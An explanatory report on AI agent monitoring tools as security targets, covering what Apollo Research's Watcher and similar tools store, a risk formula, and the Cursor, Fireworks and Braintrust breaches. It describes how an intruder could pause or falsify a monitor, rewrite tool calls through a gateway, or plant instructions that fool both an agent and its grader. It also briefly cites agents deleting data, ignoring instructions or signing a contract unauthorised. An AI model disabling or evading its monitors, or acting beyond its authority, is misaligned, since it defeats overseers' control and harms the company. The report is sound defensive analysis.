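# AI agent monitoring tools as targets for attack: what a compromise exposes and how to limit it

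## What an agent monitoring tool records and where the data goes

An AI agent monitoring tool is software that records what AI agents do and flags, scores or blocks their actions. An agent here is an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands or editing files, with limited human direction. Companies install monitoring tools because agents sometimes delete data, leak secrets or ignore instructions, and no team can read every step that hundreds of agents take. A monitoring tool needs a copy of an agent's work to judge it. The copies from every developer in a company collect in one place, including any source code and passwords the agents handled. Someone who breaks into the tool may see all of this, and with some designs could also rewrite the record or interfere with the agents.

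Coding agents show the problem most clearly. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot CLI all run on a developer's own machine. The developer types a request, or prompt, and the agent's underlying model chooses what to do. To act, the model issues a tool call, which is a request for outside software to perform one action using the inputs, or arguments, supplied. For a file read, the argument is the file's location and the result is the text inside. The agent's software returns that text to the model, which then chooses its next call. A session can include hundreds of calls. A trace is the stored record of a session, including its prompts, replies, tool calls and results. Vendors also call this record a transcript, session or trajectory.

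RAND's *Recording Agent and Model Activity, Tool Invocation, and Prompt Chains* lists more than a dozen commercial products for this kind of monitoring. A newer one is Watcher, which the British AI safety company Apollo Research announced in *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026). Apollo argued there that oversight requires "access to the data and the ability to understand it". It also publishes a detailed account of what Watcher collects and which of its parts hold passwords, so an outsider can trace a secret through the system. This openness does not indicate that Watcher is less secure than its competitors.

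### What Watcher collects and what it leaves out

According to Apollo Research's *Security*, Watcher stores the full conversation of each session: the developer's prompts, the agent's replies, every tool call with its arguments and results, and the system prompt, which holds the model's standing instructions. It also stores the agent's name, timestamps and the developer's identity. If Watcher reviewed a call before it ran, the record includes the call's context, a risk score and the outcome. Grading models, language models that judge traces for the monitor, add scores, explanations and summaries. Apollo Research's *Sessions and trajectories* also lists the machine's hostname as a session field.

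Apollo is direct about the consequence. Transcripts, it warns, "can contain source code, file contents, and any secrets the agent encountered".

Watcher does not record the screen, keystrokes, the contents of the terminal or anything a developer does outside the agent. The trace therefore excludes a password typed into a separate terminal window, but includes one in a file that the agent opens. Administrators can let developers exclude a directory. For Claude Code and Codex sessions in an excluded directory, Watcher keeps only the tool's name, the time, some identifiers and the reason the call was not graded for each call.

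### Following one password

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code why an application cannot reach its database. The agent reads the application's configuration file, which holds the database password. It then tests the connection by running a command that logs in with that password. The password now appears in the result of the file read and in the arguments of the command, and Watcher handles results and arguments differently.

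Some copies of an agent's data exist even without a monitor. Anthropic documents that Claude Code stores transcripts in plain text on the developer's machine for 30 days by default. According to Anthropic's *Data policies*, Claude Code also sends all prompts and model outputs over the network, encrypted in transit. The text of any file the model uses must be sent to it too. A monitor adds to this exposure by making more copies and moving them from many separate machines into shared storage.

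Watcher records agent activity through hooks, small programs that the agent's software runs at fixed moments. According to Anthropic, Claude Code runs hooks before and after tool calls and passes each one a structured description of the event. The Watcher client, a program on each developer's machine, registers its hooks in Claude Code. These hooks record from the transcript files that the agent already keeps, as Apollo Research explains in *Supported agents*.

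The client uploads the conversation after tool calls and at the end of each turn, so the password can reach the server while the session is still running. According to Apollo Research's *Client*, Watcher shortens tool results longer than 100,000 characters to the first 75,000 and the last 25,000, but a configuration file is far too short for this to apply. The client also keeps a small database in the developer's home directory that includes the inputs of reviewed calls, so the connection test leaves another copy of the password there. The developer can read this database, as can any unrestricted program running under the developer's account, including the agent.

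On the server, a service known as the API receives the upload and writes it to a Postgres database, either in the company's own environment or in Apollo's cloud. The password now sits there in its original form, indefinitely unless an administrator sets a retention period. Staff read the records through a web dashboard, and Apollo Research's *Organization settings* sets out three default roles:

- Members see only their own sessions.
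- Administrators can read everybody's sessions, unless the company turns on a restriction that is off by default.
- Org-viewers see the scores and explanations for every session, and the arguments and results of flagged tool calls. For other people's remaining content they need an approval, which lasts up to eight hours.

If Watcher flags the connection test, every org-viewer can read the password. The people who run the database can read it either way. Apollo Research tells operators to back up the database and warns that the dumps contain sensitive data, so anyone with access to the backup storage can read the password too.

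Some of the data then goes to grading models. By default, Watcher lets read-only tools through without grading, according to Apollo Research's product overview, *Watcher*, so the file read is not sent to a grading model at that moment. The connection test probably is. In the default configuration, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna scores a command first, and Anthropic's claude-opus-4-7 scores it if the cheaper model does not clear it. The server makes these requests with the company's own keys, and the developer's machine never contacts the grading providers.

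Apollo's documentation is inconsistent about how much data the graders receive. Its security page lists prompts, agent output and tool results among the content that grading calls send to the provider. Its settings page describes a grader that receives the developer's messages and the tool calls with their arguments, but no tool output. Both can be true if live graders receive the smaller set of data and later reviews use the larger one, though Apollo does not say so. Either way, grading the connection test would send the password to an outside model provider, because the password is in the arguments. A cautious company should assume that the text of the configuration file is sent too.

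Finally, Watcher can send alerts to the workplace chat service Slack if an administrator has connected it. When a call's score reaches the flag threshold (7 out of 10 by default), Watcher posts the tool's name, its arguments and the working directory. Anyone in the Slack channel can read the alert, whatever their permissions in Watcher. Before posting, Watcher masks credentials (passwords, keys or tokens that grant access to a system) in formats it recognises, such as private keys and passwords inside web addresses. A credential in an unusual format can slip through. For instance, a database password that follows a command-line flag matches none of the examples Apollo gives. The masking applies only to the Slack message, and the stored trace keeps the original.

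Some companies instead collect traces at a gateway, a server that an organisation's requests to AI models pass through. The networking company Tailscale sells one called Aperture, and Watcher can take its data from there. Tailscale's *How Aperture works* states that Aperture captures the full body of each request and response. Users can review their own sessions, and administrators can review those of the whole organisation. When the agent passes the tool result to the model, Aperture captures the configuration file's text. The text will usually appear again in later requests, since agents tend to resend the conversation so far. Aperture masks standard login headers in its stored captures, but this doesn't hide a password in the body of a request. The gateway also holds the organisation's credentials for model providers and other connected services, so individual developers don't need any.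 Cloudflare's gateway also keeps logs by default, and Cloudflare's *Logging* lists the prompt and the response among their possible contents.

### Observing and blocking

Some monitoring tools only observe what an agent does, while others can also stop an action before the agent takes it. Watcher does both. Apollo Research's *Blocking and trailing review* calls the first trailing review and the second blocking review.

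Trailing review runs on the server, lagging behind the live session. It writes summaries, and once a session has been quiet for an hour, it runs a more thorough security check if the stronger grading model scored any of the session's calls at 7 or more. It never interrupts the agent or adds to its context, the text the model works from. Apollo's older product overview described a feature that let Watcher add a suggestion to the context when scores passed a threshold, which the agent would see as a system reminder. An intruder who controlled a monitor with this feature could send messages to every agent it watches.

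Blocking review pauses the agent while Watcher decides on a proposed call. Watcher first applies fixed settings for each tool, then rules that match patterns in the command text. If these don't decide the call, the cheap grading model can approve it but cannot refuse it. The stronger model then scores the call from 1 to 10, and Watcher compares the score with the tool's thresholds to allow the call, deny it or ask the developer. An administrator can also run the pipeline in observe mode, in which Watcher records what it would have decided and lets ordinary calls proceed.

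Which calls a monitoring tool can review before they run depends on the agent. Claude Code submits every call. Codex submits only those for which it would ask permission, such as commands it classifies as dangerous, and the rest run unreviewed and are only recorded. Codex also has its own blocking reviewer. In OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a separate agent answers permission requests in place of a person.

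Gateways offer the same choice. Tailscale's *Guardrails* describes hooks in the Aperture gateway that hold a request or response until an outside program answers, and other hooks that receive a copy after the response is complete. Besides allowing or blocking traffic, a guardrail can change a tool call's arguments, point the call at a different tool or delete it. If the guardrail program fails, Aperture by default lets the traffic through unchecked. Watcher by default asks the developer when grading fails.

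### Read, write and command compromise

A read compromise of a monitor lets the attacker see its records, a write compromise lets them alter those records, and a command compromise lets them use the monitor's power over agents and machines. How much the attacker gains depends on which part of the monitor they reach. The documented designs of Watcher and Aperture imply roughly the following.

| Part under the attacker's control | Read | Write | Command |
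|---|---|---|---|
| Watcher administrator account | All sessions, by default | Delete a session's content | Change review settings for every machine |
| Watcher API service | All sessions | Alter or delete records | Send altered settings to every machine |
| Database backup | All sessions up to its date | None | None |
| Slack alert channel | Alerts, partly masked | None | None |
| One developer's machine | That developer's sessions | False or missing uploads | Review settings on that machine |
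| Gateway with guardrails | All traffic through it | Stored captures | Change or replace tool calls |

An attacker needs the least access to read stored data. A stolen administrator login, a copied backup or one service's database credentials would be enough to get the password in the configuration file. Four of Watcher's server programs hold database credentials: the API, the worker that writes reviews, the scheduler that triggers them and the clean-up program that deletes old content. Apollo states that the scheduler reads no session content, but an attacker who took it over might still be able to use its credentials to open the database, and Apollo tells customers to include it when they list the programs with database access.

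An attacker who can write to the database could delete the record of the file read from the trace, or change a refusal to an approval, and leave investigators with a false account of how the password got out. Watcher's ordinary upload path permits smaller changes. Watcher keeps one current decision for each tool call in a session. A client's own evaluation can replace that decision, and a late upload can overwrite a newer human answer. These rules let Watcher reconcile reports from clients and gateways, but someone who stole a developer's sign-in could probably exploit them in that developer's sessions. Apollo also offers keys that can write to sessions belonging to different owners, though no upload can change who owns an existing session.

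Watcher controls machines through a settings document. By default in new organisations, each running client fetches the current version every few minutes and installs it as the machine's baseline. An attacker with an administrator account could save a version that switches every machine to paused mode. Watcher would then stop grading and applying its rules, leaving the agents' own permission prompts as almost the only check. The attacker could also save a version that denies every call, halting work. But the attacker cannot use the document to order an agent to do anything. To cause damage through an agent, they would still have to get it to propose a harmful action, for instance by planting instructions in text it reads.

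An attacker who controls a gateway that edits tool calls doesn't need that extra step. Watcher's own enforcement hook for Aperture already edits calls. When Watcher refuses a call, the hook can replace it with a harmless command that displays a notice, and the agent's software runs that command on the developer's machine even though the model never proposed it. An attacker could replace the connection test with a command that sends the configuration file to an outside server, and only the agent's own permission checks or an attentive developer could stop it. Tailscale observes that models often mention that a call was edited, which gives the developer some chance of catching the swap, though probably after the command has run.

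## Judging whether the monitor is a worthwhile target

A stolen administrator login for a monitor like Watcher would open every developer's sessions. Whether attackers would go to the trouble of stealing one depends on what else they could reach for the same effort. Whether a company should install the monitor anyway depends on what its agents might do without one. The case for calling the monitor an unusually good target has four premises:

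1. A monitor gathers records from many agents in one place.
2. The records contain whatever secrets the agents saw.
3. Other systems trust the monitor, and it often has power over agents or machines.
4. One vendor may serve many customers.

If all four premises are true, a single break-in gets an attacker what would otherwise take dozens or hundreds, so the attacker can justify spending more effort on it. But some of the premises can be true without the others. A company that self-hosts the monitor, running it on infrastructure the company controls, mostly avoids the danger of sharing a vendor, although it still runs the same flawed software as every other customer.

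The monitor's power depends on its design, but an attacker may be able to extend it. Elastic, a maker of search and security software, wrote a script that approves and records every action by the coding agent Cursor. It is meant only to keep a record, but for some events Cursor lets the script's reply decide whether an action goes ahead. An attacker who replaced the script could therefore block those actions.

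### Who has made the argument

People in the security industry were already making this argument about their own products. SentinelOne sells software that monitors companies' computers for intrusions. In 2025 it warned that attackers who compromise a security vendor may learn how thousands of customers protect themselves, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity vendors are themselves under attack by hackers, SentinelOne says*. SentinelOne had also traced about 1,000 applications for jobs at the company to North Korean operations.

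In *Security Vendors Are Constantly Being Attacked*, Uren (2025) reports that SentinelOne's security chief, Alex Stamos, guessed that attackers had picked the company to reach its many customers in the cryptocurrency industry, since there are easier ways to make money than breaking into a security vendor. If so, the danger to any one customer depends partly on who the other customers are. The SolarWinds attackers of 2020 got in through network-monitoring software, and in 2017 attackers tampered with a clean-up program from the security company Avast. People downloaded the altered program more than 2 million times, but the attackers went on to a second stage on only 40 computers. Uren also describes criminals who buy stolen passwords, find that some of them open the victim's security tools, and change the settings to make their activity less likely to be noticed, as an attacker could do by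 pausing Watcher across a company.

More recently, Miggo Security found a flaw in LangSmith, a platform for tracing AI applications, that let an attacker take over a user's account. Miggo called the platform "a high-value target" because it handles nearly a billion events a day and its traces often keep the raw inputs and outputs of tool calls, which can include database queries, customer records and source code. The flaw exposed every cloud customer at once, but Miggo pointed out that sharing a vendor also had an advantage, because LangChain, which makes LangSmith, could fix the flaw for all of them at once. Self-hosting customers had to install the patch themselves. LangChain found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. *Hack the AI Brain* (Underhill, 2026) concludes from the case that companies should protect such platforms as critical infrastructure.

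In May 2026 Braintrust, which sells tools for testing and tracing AI systems, discovered that intruders had got into one of its cloud accounts. Jaime Blasco, technology chief of the security company Nudge Security, said in SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach* that every such tool "becomes a credential warehouse" and that these warehouses are "now a tier-one target". The intruders probably obtained keys to AI models that customers had stored with Braintrust on purpose, unlike the secrets Miggo was worried about, which traces pick up by accident. A company could lose such keys even if it kept every password out of its traces.

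Miggo and Nudge both sell security products, so they gain from alarm. The makers of monitoring tools gain from reassurance, yet they largely agree that their tools are worthwhile targets. LangChain says it treats LangSmith as "security-critical infrastructure". Apollo Research's job advert *Product Security Engineer* says that Watcher "accesses highly sensitive information" and that the new engineer should give attackers as few ways in through Watcher as possible. Watcher processes billions of tokens (short chunks of text) a month for engineering teams at a number of companies. Apollo's *Security Engineer* advert says that its own staff put about 400 billion tokens a month through AI agents, which makes the company "both a target and a testbed". A customer that lets Apollo host its records therefore also takes on some risk from Apollo's own agents.

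These are all judgements about what an attacker would want. None of these companies has counted how often attackers target monitors compared with other systems.

### When a monitor holds every action

A breached monitor reveals everything a company's agents did only if the company connected every agent to it, the monitor kept the full content of every session, and nobody excluded or deleted anything. For a single Claude Code session on a machine with a working Watcher client and no excluded directories, a breach would reveal almost everything, since Watcher shortens only very long tool results. Apollo Research advertises risk scoring for "every action", but a thief can take whatever Watcher has recorded, whether or not it was scored. By default, Watcher records the use of read-only tools without scoring it.

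Government advice encourages companies to record everything their agents do. In May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand published joint guidance on agents (CISA, 2026). According to TechInformed, it tells operators to monitor all of an agent's operations, including prompts, tool calls, memory and internal reasoning. If a company stores all of this, its monitor becomes about as valuable to a thief as it can be.

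More than half of deployed agents run without security oversight or logging, according to a 2026 survey by the software vendor Gravitee, cited in Security Boulevard's *Meta's AI Safety Chief Couldn't Stop Her Own Agent* (2026). A company with a monitor will still have gaps, such as agents the tool does not support and machines where the hooks have stopped working. Apollo Research describes sessions whose transcripts never reached the server, leaving only records that a tool call took place. Each Watcher client reports every 15 minutes whether its hooks are in place, and an optional inventory lists the coding agents on every machine, so an administrator can find many of the gaps. An intruder with access to those reports could also learn which agents are unmonitored.

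Some monitoring tools save storage by keeping only a sample of sessions, but a sample is still likely to capture a secret that appears in many sessions. Suppose a tool keeps one session in ten, chosen at random, and the same database password appears in 20 sessions over a year. The chance that the tool misses all 20 is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the chance that it stores the password is about 88%. For a secret that appears in only one session, the chance is 10%.

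Keeping only metadata (who ran a session, when, and with which tools) makes a much bigger difference. A loose comparison is the breach at Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used, though not to monitor agents. The data that OpenAI listed as possibly affected consisted of account names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details, referring websites and account identifiers, with no passwords or source code. The most obvious use for such data is writing convincing fraudulent emails.

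### What the monitor adds to existing exposure

A sceptic could reply that the model provider already sees all of this. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security chiefs, confirms that prompts, retrieved text and tool results may go to the provider even when the agent runs on the company's own machines. A company that trusts a provider with its source code has therefore already accepted much of the risk.

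The monitor keeps a second copy of session content, which attackers can steal without breaching the model provider. It may also hold more than any single provider does, because Watcher combines sessions from Claude Code, Codex and Copilot CLI. Its default grading models come from OpenAI and Anthropic, so a company that uses only Claude Code will start sending session content to OpenAI if it installs Watcher with the default settings. Some companies have a zero data retention agreement, in which a provider promises not to keep prompts and responses after processing them. For those companies, the monitor's copy may be the only lasting one outside the developers' machines.

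The monitor's copy is also easier to search. Apollo's product overview describes a dashboard where reviewers can sort sessions by severity and filter them by type of failure, and the default security monitor scores sessions for "secret and credential exposure". An intruder with the same access as the security team could use these features to find a leaked password as quickly as the team can.

Transcripts also lie on developers' own machines, and these are often easier to get at. For a study by the security company SpecterOps, Kramer (2026), in *Blacklight*, catalogued what four coding agents leave behind: Codex, Claude Code, Cursor and the command-line version of Google's Antigravity. The main kinds of file were these:

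- Login files may hold tokens that let a thief act as the developer, and sometimes others that renew the access after the first ones expire.
- Settings files can contain keys for cloud services. They also show which folders the agent trusts and whether it needs permission to run commands.
- Saved sessions show what the developer asked for. They may include commands with passwords in them, internal web addresses, server names and deployment procedures.
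- Indexes and project files show which work is recent and which code matters most to the developer.
- Connection settings list the databases, ticketing systems and other services that the agent can use.

Kramer argues that these files are valuable even when they contain no passwords. An intruder can combine them to learn who the developer is, which systems the developer can reach and how much the agent may do without asking. Kramer also considers them easier to read than browser data or most credentials stored on a machine. Theft is also hard to notice, because standard file monitoring on a Mac reports changes to a file but cannot confirm that anyone read it.

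Kramer, an intern at SpecterOps, took under four weeks to build a toolkit for finding and ranking the files with help from Codex, so attackers could probably build one too. The published demonstrations, which come from Kramer's own computers, show what these agents can leave behind but not how many companies' machines hold working passwords at any given time.

An attacker who is already on a developer's machine may learn more about that developer than the monitor could reveal, because the machine also holds login tokens. The monitor is attractive because it holds every developer's transcripts. Suppose a company has 500 developers, and each year an attacker has a 2% chance of getting into any given machine and a 1% chance of getting into the monitor. On average, the company loses 10 developers' transcripts a year from the machines and 5 from the monitor, so by this measure the monitor adds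 less exposure than the company already had. But the losses from the machines are likely to come a few at a time, while the monitor's average of 5 comes from a 1% chance of losing all 500 at once.

The monitor's records also go back further. Claude Code deletes local transcripts after 30 days by default, so after two years of steady use, a monitor that deletes nothing would hold about 24 times as much history for each developer as the developer's own machine.

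The last objection is that an unmonitored agent may be the larger risk. Security Boulevard reports that Meta's AI safety chief could not stop her own agent from her phone, and 88% of the organisations in Gravitee's survey had a confirmed or suspected security incident involving agents within a year. Ordinary access controls do not catch every such failure. In an example from OpenAI, an agent that processes invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse, and might renew it to keep the invoices moving. The supplier and the amount could both be within its permissions, even though nobody had authorised it to enter into a contract. A monitor that compares the action with the original request might catch this.

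This objection may well be right for many companies. It depends on how likely and how costly the two kinds of incident are.

### The break-even condition

Let p_a be the probability that a company suffers an agent incident in a given year, and L_a the cost if it does. Without a monitor, the company's expected loss, meaning the average over many such years, is p_a × L_a. Now let r be the share of that loss that a monitor prevents. With the monitor installed, the expected loss from agents falls to p_a × (1 − r) × L_a. The company also takes on a new expected loss, p_m × L_m, where p_m is the yearly probability of a monitor breach and L_m is the cost that the breach adds. The monitor lowers the total when it prevents more than it adds:

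p_a × r × L_a > p_m × L_m

Suppose a company has a 10% chance each year of an agent incident costing $2 million, and its monitor prevents half of the loss. The monitor then saves 0.10 × 0.50 × $2 million, or $100,000 a year on average. If there is also a 1% chance each year of a monitor breach that adds $10 million in costs, the average annual cost of a breach is 0.01 × $10 million, which is also $100,000, so the company breaks even. These figures and the variations below are invented.

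| Change to the invented figures | Loss prevented per year | Loss added per year | Result of installing the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $100,000 | $100,000 | Even |
| The monitor only records, and r falls to 10% | $20,000 | $100,000 | $80,000 worse |
| A monitor breach is twice as likely | $100,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 worse |
| Storing less data cuts the cost of a breach to $3 million | $100,000 | $30,000 | $70,000 better |

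The same monitoring product can be a good or a bad purchase depending on how the company sets it up. The company also has a fair amount of control over how much damage a breach of the monitor would do, because it can decide how much data the monitor stores.

L_m covers only the cost that a breach of the monitor adds to existing exposure. If an intruder finds a password in the monitor that they already took from a developer's laptop, the second theft adds little. Most of the cost counts toward L_m if the monitor is the only place where two years of sessions from 500 developers are stored together.

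The inequality also leaves out the price of running the monitor. Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* puts the overhead of its real-time monitor at 3–5% of what a company spends on agents. A company that spends $1 million a year on agents would pay $30,000 to $50,000 for the monitor, enough to decide a case as close as the one above.

### Inputs nobody has measured

Apollo reports that Watcher catches 93% of high-severity failures and wrongly flags under 1% of harmless tool calls. The 93% cannot be used as r, because it is a detection rate and r is the share of the potential loss that the monitor prevents. A monitor can detect a failure after the damage, or warn a developer who approves the action anyway, and it detects nothing in agents it does not cover. Suppose, again with invented figures apart from Apollo's, that a monitor covers half of a company's agents, detects 93% of serious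 failures in them and stops 80% of those in time. If the potential loss is spread evenly across the agents, r is 0.50 × 0.93 × 0.80, or about 37%. In the worked example, this would reduce the yearly saving from $100,000 to about $74,000, and the monitor would no longer pay for itself.

Gravitee's 88% is no better as a value for p_a, because it combines confirmed and suspected incidents and doesn't indicate how serious they were. The probability and the cost in the formula have to describe the same kind of incident. Someone who multiplied 88% by a $2 million loss would conclude that the average company loses $1.76 million a year to its agents, and could use that to justify almost any monitor.

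Companies can at least roughly estimate the risk from their own agents. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job* suggests asking what untrusted content an agent reads, what actions it can take and on whose behalf, and how far the damage could spread. Anthropic considers agent-specific risk near zero if the agent reads nothing an attacker could have written. That seems too optimistic, because an agent can delete the wrong database without an attacker's involvement. To estimate the potential damage, OpenAI's guide proposes finding the most consequential thing the agent can complete before a person or another system has to approve it. A company can usually work this out from the agent's permissions.

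The probability of a monitor breach is harder to estimate. Cases such as Braintrust's show that breaches happen, but calculating a rate would require knowing how many monitoring tools are in use and how many breaches nobody has noticed or disclosed. There is no public count of either. The added cost of a breach is just as uncertain. Braintrust said that at least one customer was affected and that three others had reported suspicious jumps in their use of AI models, but the reports include no estimate of the financial damage.

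### Where the formula misleads

Correlated failures are one problem, because r does not stay fixed when the monitor is compromised. An intruder who controls the monitor can switch off its blocking, which brings r down to zero, and can then try to turn the agents against the company. Average losses can still be added together, even if the two kinds of incident tend to happen at the same time.

In the example with invented figures, if the chance of an agent incident rises from 10% to 50% in a year with a monitor breach and the monitor prevents none of the damage, the expected loss from agents in that year is $1 million, up from $100,000 with a working monitor. Such a breach has a 1% chance of happening, so the correlation adds about $9,000 to the average yearly loss. That is small next to the $100,000 already in the sum, but it would be much larger for a company whose agents can do tens of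 millions of dollars of damage.

The agent and the grading model can also make correlated mistakes, which are harder to notice. Apollo argues that models from the same company can share blind spots, and uses models from different suppliers for that reason. If a hidden instruction on a web page fools both the agent and the model that judges it, the monitor performs worst on the attacks it was bought to stop, and an average detection rate would not reveal this.

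The formula also treats the probability of a breach as a fixed property of the monitor, but attackers choose their targets. If Stamos is right about the cryptocurrency customers, a vendor becomes more attractive with every valuable customer it signs, and p_m rises for existing customers even if their own setup hasn't changed. Apollo Research has said that many organisations now use Watcher and that it is enlarging its security team to deal with what it called, in a hiring notice, "human and non-human adversaries". A company's estimate from when it bought its monitor could be out of date a year later.

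Two risks can have the same average loss but very different worst cases. In the worked example, the company swaps part of a 10% chance of losing $2 million for a 1% chance of losing $10 million. A large bank might not mind, but a start-up with $5 million in the account might not survive the rarer loss and could sensibly refuse the swap. Some of the harm also falls on people outside the company, such as customers whose records can appear in traces and who had no say in the decision to install a monitor.

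In an open letter that Uren quotes, JPMorgan Chase's security chief, Patrick Opet, warned that reliance on a small number of software service providers creates a "concentration risk to global critical infrastructure". A thousand companies could each apply the formula correctly and decide that the same hosted monitor was worth having, and an intruder who compromised that monitor could then reach all of them.

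Finally, the formula compares an agent with a monitor to the same agent without one, but a company has other choices. AI Now Institute, a research organisation, advises against using any agent that reads untrusted data if it can also run arbitrary code or reach security-critical systems. Many coding agents fit that description. A company that followed this advice would not need a monitor for those tasks, but it would have to do the work some other way, and the formula leaves out the cost of doing so.

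## What attackers did with stolen agent traces

The harm from a monitor breach depends on what a thief can do with the traces. One of the best-documented thefts happened at Cursor, which makes a code editor with a coding agent. In autumn 2026 an attacker copied some of Cursor's traces and used credentials in them to access other services. The attacker then published malicious software where Cursor's users would download it.

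Cursor kept these traces to train AI models. They did not come from a monitoring tool, but they were the same kind of record that one collects. They show how a thief can get from a trace to a credential, and from there to systems unrelated to the original store.

### From a supplier's key to a malicious extension

Fireworks AI runs AI models on behalf of more than 10,000 customers, including Cursor. On 6 October 2026 it discovered that an intruder was using its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reconstructs what happened next from the companies' statements. The intruder read the settings of customers' model evaluation jobs, and some of those settings contained API keys, the credentials a program uses to call another company's service. Fireworks said at the time that it had no evidence of access to customers' datasets or training data.

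A month later, Fireworks had found that the losses also included billing information and datasets, and investigators blamed a well-known, financially motivated criminal group, as Greig reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026). In a second break-in on 24 October, an intruder reached more customer data through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. That breach included tens of thousands of files, according to an unnamed source in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Fireworks has not explained how the intruder obtained the first set of credentials.

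Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* describes how the attacker got from Fireworks to Cursor's users:

1. Cursor had issued Fireworks an access key to a storage bucket, an online store for large amounts of data, which it used to share data with Fireworks. The bucket was read-only. Fireworks exposed the key, and the attacker used it to copy data.
2. The bucket held coding-agent traces, mostly from 2025. A small number contained credentials that had escaped redaction, the removal or masking of sensitive text.
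3. Starting with those credentials, the attacker got into several online services that Cursor used for its own work. They held archived source code, customer support emails, summaries of some agent conversations, and credentials that users had sent to the support team.
4. With a credential from Cursor's internal data, the attacker placed altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension on the cache that supplies Cursor's extension marketplace.

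The extension is an add-on that lets developers use Claude Code inside the editor. Cursor's marketplace gets its extensions from a public registry, Open VSX, and serves copies from the cache. The attacker changed only the cached copies, so a developer who checked the version on Open VSX would have found nothing wrong. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims by tampering with software or a supplier they trust.

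The malicious extension was available for roughly 11 hours on 29 October, from about 2:27 am to 1:35 pm Pacific time. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, it sent the attacker the names of the computer and user, the folders in use, the email address in the developer's Git settings, and the names of environment variables. It also tried to install a lasting back door by adding the attacker's login key to the machine and opening a connection to the attacker's server. The key's label was "svc-telemetry", presumably to make it look like a routine reporting service.

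The attacker could not log in through the back door on most machines because it needed administrator rights that the extension did not have. Cursor still advised anyone with an infected machine to replace every credential accessible from it.

At most 5,000 people received the malicious copy. Cursor called these 5,000 people "affected" in its first notice, but said in a later update only that they "potentially received" it, so the number of infected machines may be much lower. Cursor has not said how many people installed the extension.

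The timing of the earlier steps is also unclear. Cursor doesn't say when the attacker copied the bucket, and it describes discovering the intrusion before it describes the extension. If events happened in that order, the attacker still had at least one working credential after Cursor had started replacing credentials.

### Why so few credentials were enough

The breach exposed traces for fewer than 0.05% of Cursor's users and API credentials for fewer than 0.01% of its customers. Dividing one percentage by the other would not give the share of traces that held a credential, because one customer can be a company with many users.

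That was little protection, because the attacker needed only one working credential. Suppose, with invented figures, that a thief copies 100,000 traces and one in 10,000 contains a credential, which gives the thief ten credentials. If each has a 20% chance of still working and opening something useful, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%, even though 99.99% of the traces contain no credential. With only one credential, it would be 20%. This assumes the credentials are independent. If all ten came from one team that replaces its keys every month, they would probably all have expired together, and the thief's chances would be lower.

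A thief can search 100,000 traces for keys with little effort because many kinds of key have a recognisable format. Watcher uses these formats to mask some keys in its Slack alerts.

A company can't assume that old credentials no longer work. Most of Cursor's traces were at least nine months old by October 2026. The attacker may have used credentials from the newer ones, but Cursor had to ask other companies to revoke keys found in the traces, which suggests it thought some of them might still work.

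Each break-in also gave the attacker material that was not in the bucket, such as the credentials in support emails. By the last step, the attack put people at risk whose traces had not leaked. For example, a developer who used Cursor's Privacy Mode had no prompts or code in the bucket but could still have downloaded the malicious extension.

Credentials from these traces gave access to Cursor's own services. The simplest explanation is that Cursor's employees use Cursor and some of their sessions were in the bucket, but Cursor has not confirmed this.

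Even a key that gives access only to an AI model can be worth stealing. Fireworks linked the attack it suffered to LLMjacking, in which criminals steal access to AI models, often to resell it, and leave the victim with the bill. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes underground markets for such credentials. Greig reports that in cases Google's incident responders handled, fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day, and some organisations had run up $1 million in charges by the time they cut off the access. A thief with a few thousand traces therefore has a good reason to search them for model keys, whoever owns the keys.

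### How far the case applies to a monitor

The main lesson for a monitor is that read access can be enough for an attacker to compromise other systems. The attacker could not change anything in Cursor's bucket, and the bucket had no control over any agent. In the terms used for Watcher and Aperture, this was only a read compromise, yet the attacker still got code into a marketplace that developers trusted. Someone who steals a backup of a monitor's database could do the same if its traces contain the right credential.

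A monitor may well contain more of these credentials than Cursor's bucket did. If the explanation about Cursor's employees is right, the useful sessions were in the bucket more or less by accident, whereas a company's monitor collects its employees' sessions deliberately, and those are the sessions most likely to contain keys to the company's own systems. The sessions in a monitor are also newer. Watcher uploads a conversation while the session is still running, while Cursor described its bucket as storage for historical analysis, separate from what customers were sending at the time. A thief with lasting access to a monitor could steal a password within minutes of an agent using it.

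Other features of the case apply less well to agent monitoring. An outsider had a key to Cursor's bucket because Cursor was sharing traces in bulk with a company that trained and ran models for it. A company that monitors its agents does not need to do this. If it hosts the monitor itself, it may be able to avoid giving any supplier standing access to the stored traces, though it will probably still send some of their content to grading models. It can also delete traces after a few months, when its security team may have little use for them, whereas a training set stays useful for as long as the company builds models. Cursor's bucket also mixed sessions from many customers, which a self-hosted monitor would not.

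The case doesn't show how likely a monitor breach is, because a break-in at a model supplier reveals very little about the defences of a monitoring tool. The Braintrust breach is closer in that respect, but the keys at risk there had been stored by customers on purpose, so an attacker would not have had to search traces for them. Neither case shows an attacker both breaking into a monitoring tool and using a password that an agent had happened to read.

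### Notion's transcripts

Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, also lost data through Fireworks. It used Fireworks to classify people's chats with its AI assistant so that customers could see how they were using AI. A monitor does something similar when it sends traces to an outside provider for grading, so Notion is a better comparison than Cursor in this respect.

Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) says the theft affected under 1% of workspaces. For the vast majority of those, the stolen transcripts had no label identifying their author or workspace. They also contained no tool call results. A stolen transcript of a session like the one with the database password would have lacked the configuration file's text, but it would have included any password typed into the chat. Notion told affected customers to replace any passwords they had pasted in. It has not reported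 that anyone misused one.

Removing the labels makes a thief's work harder, but the text of a chat can still identify its author. Someone asking for help with a login error may well paste in both the password and the server's address.

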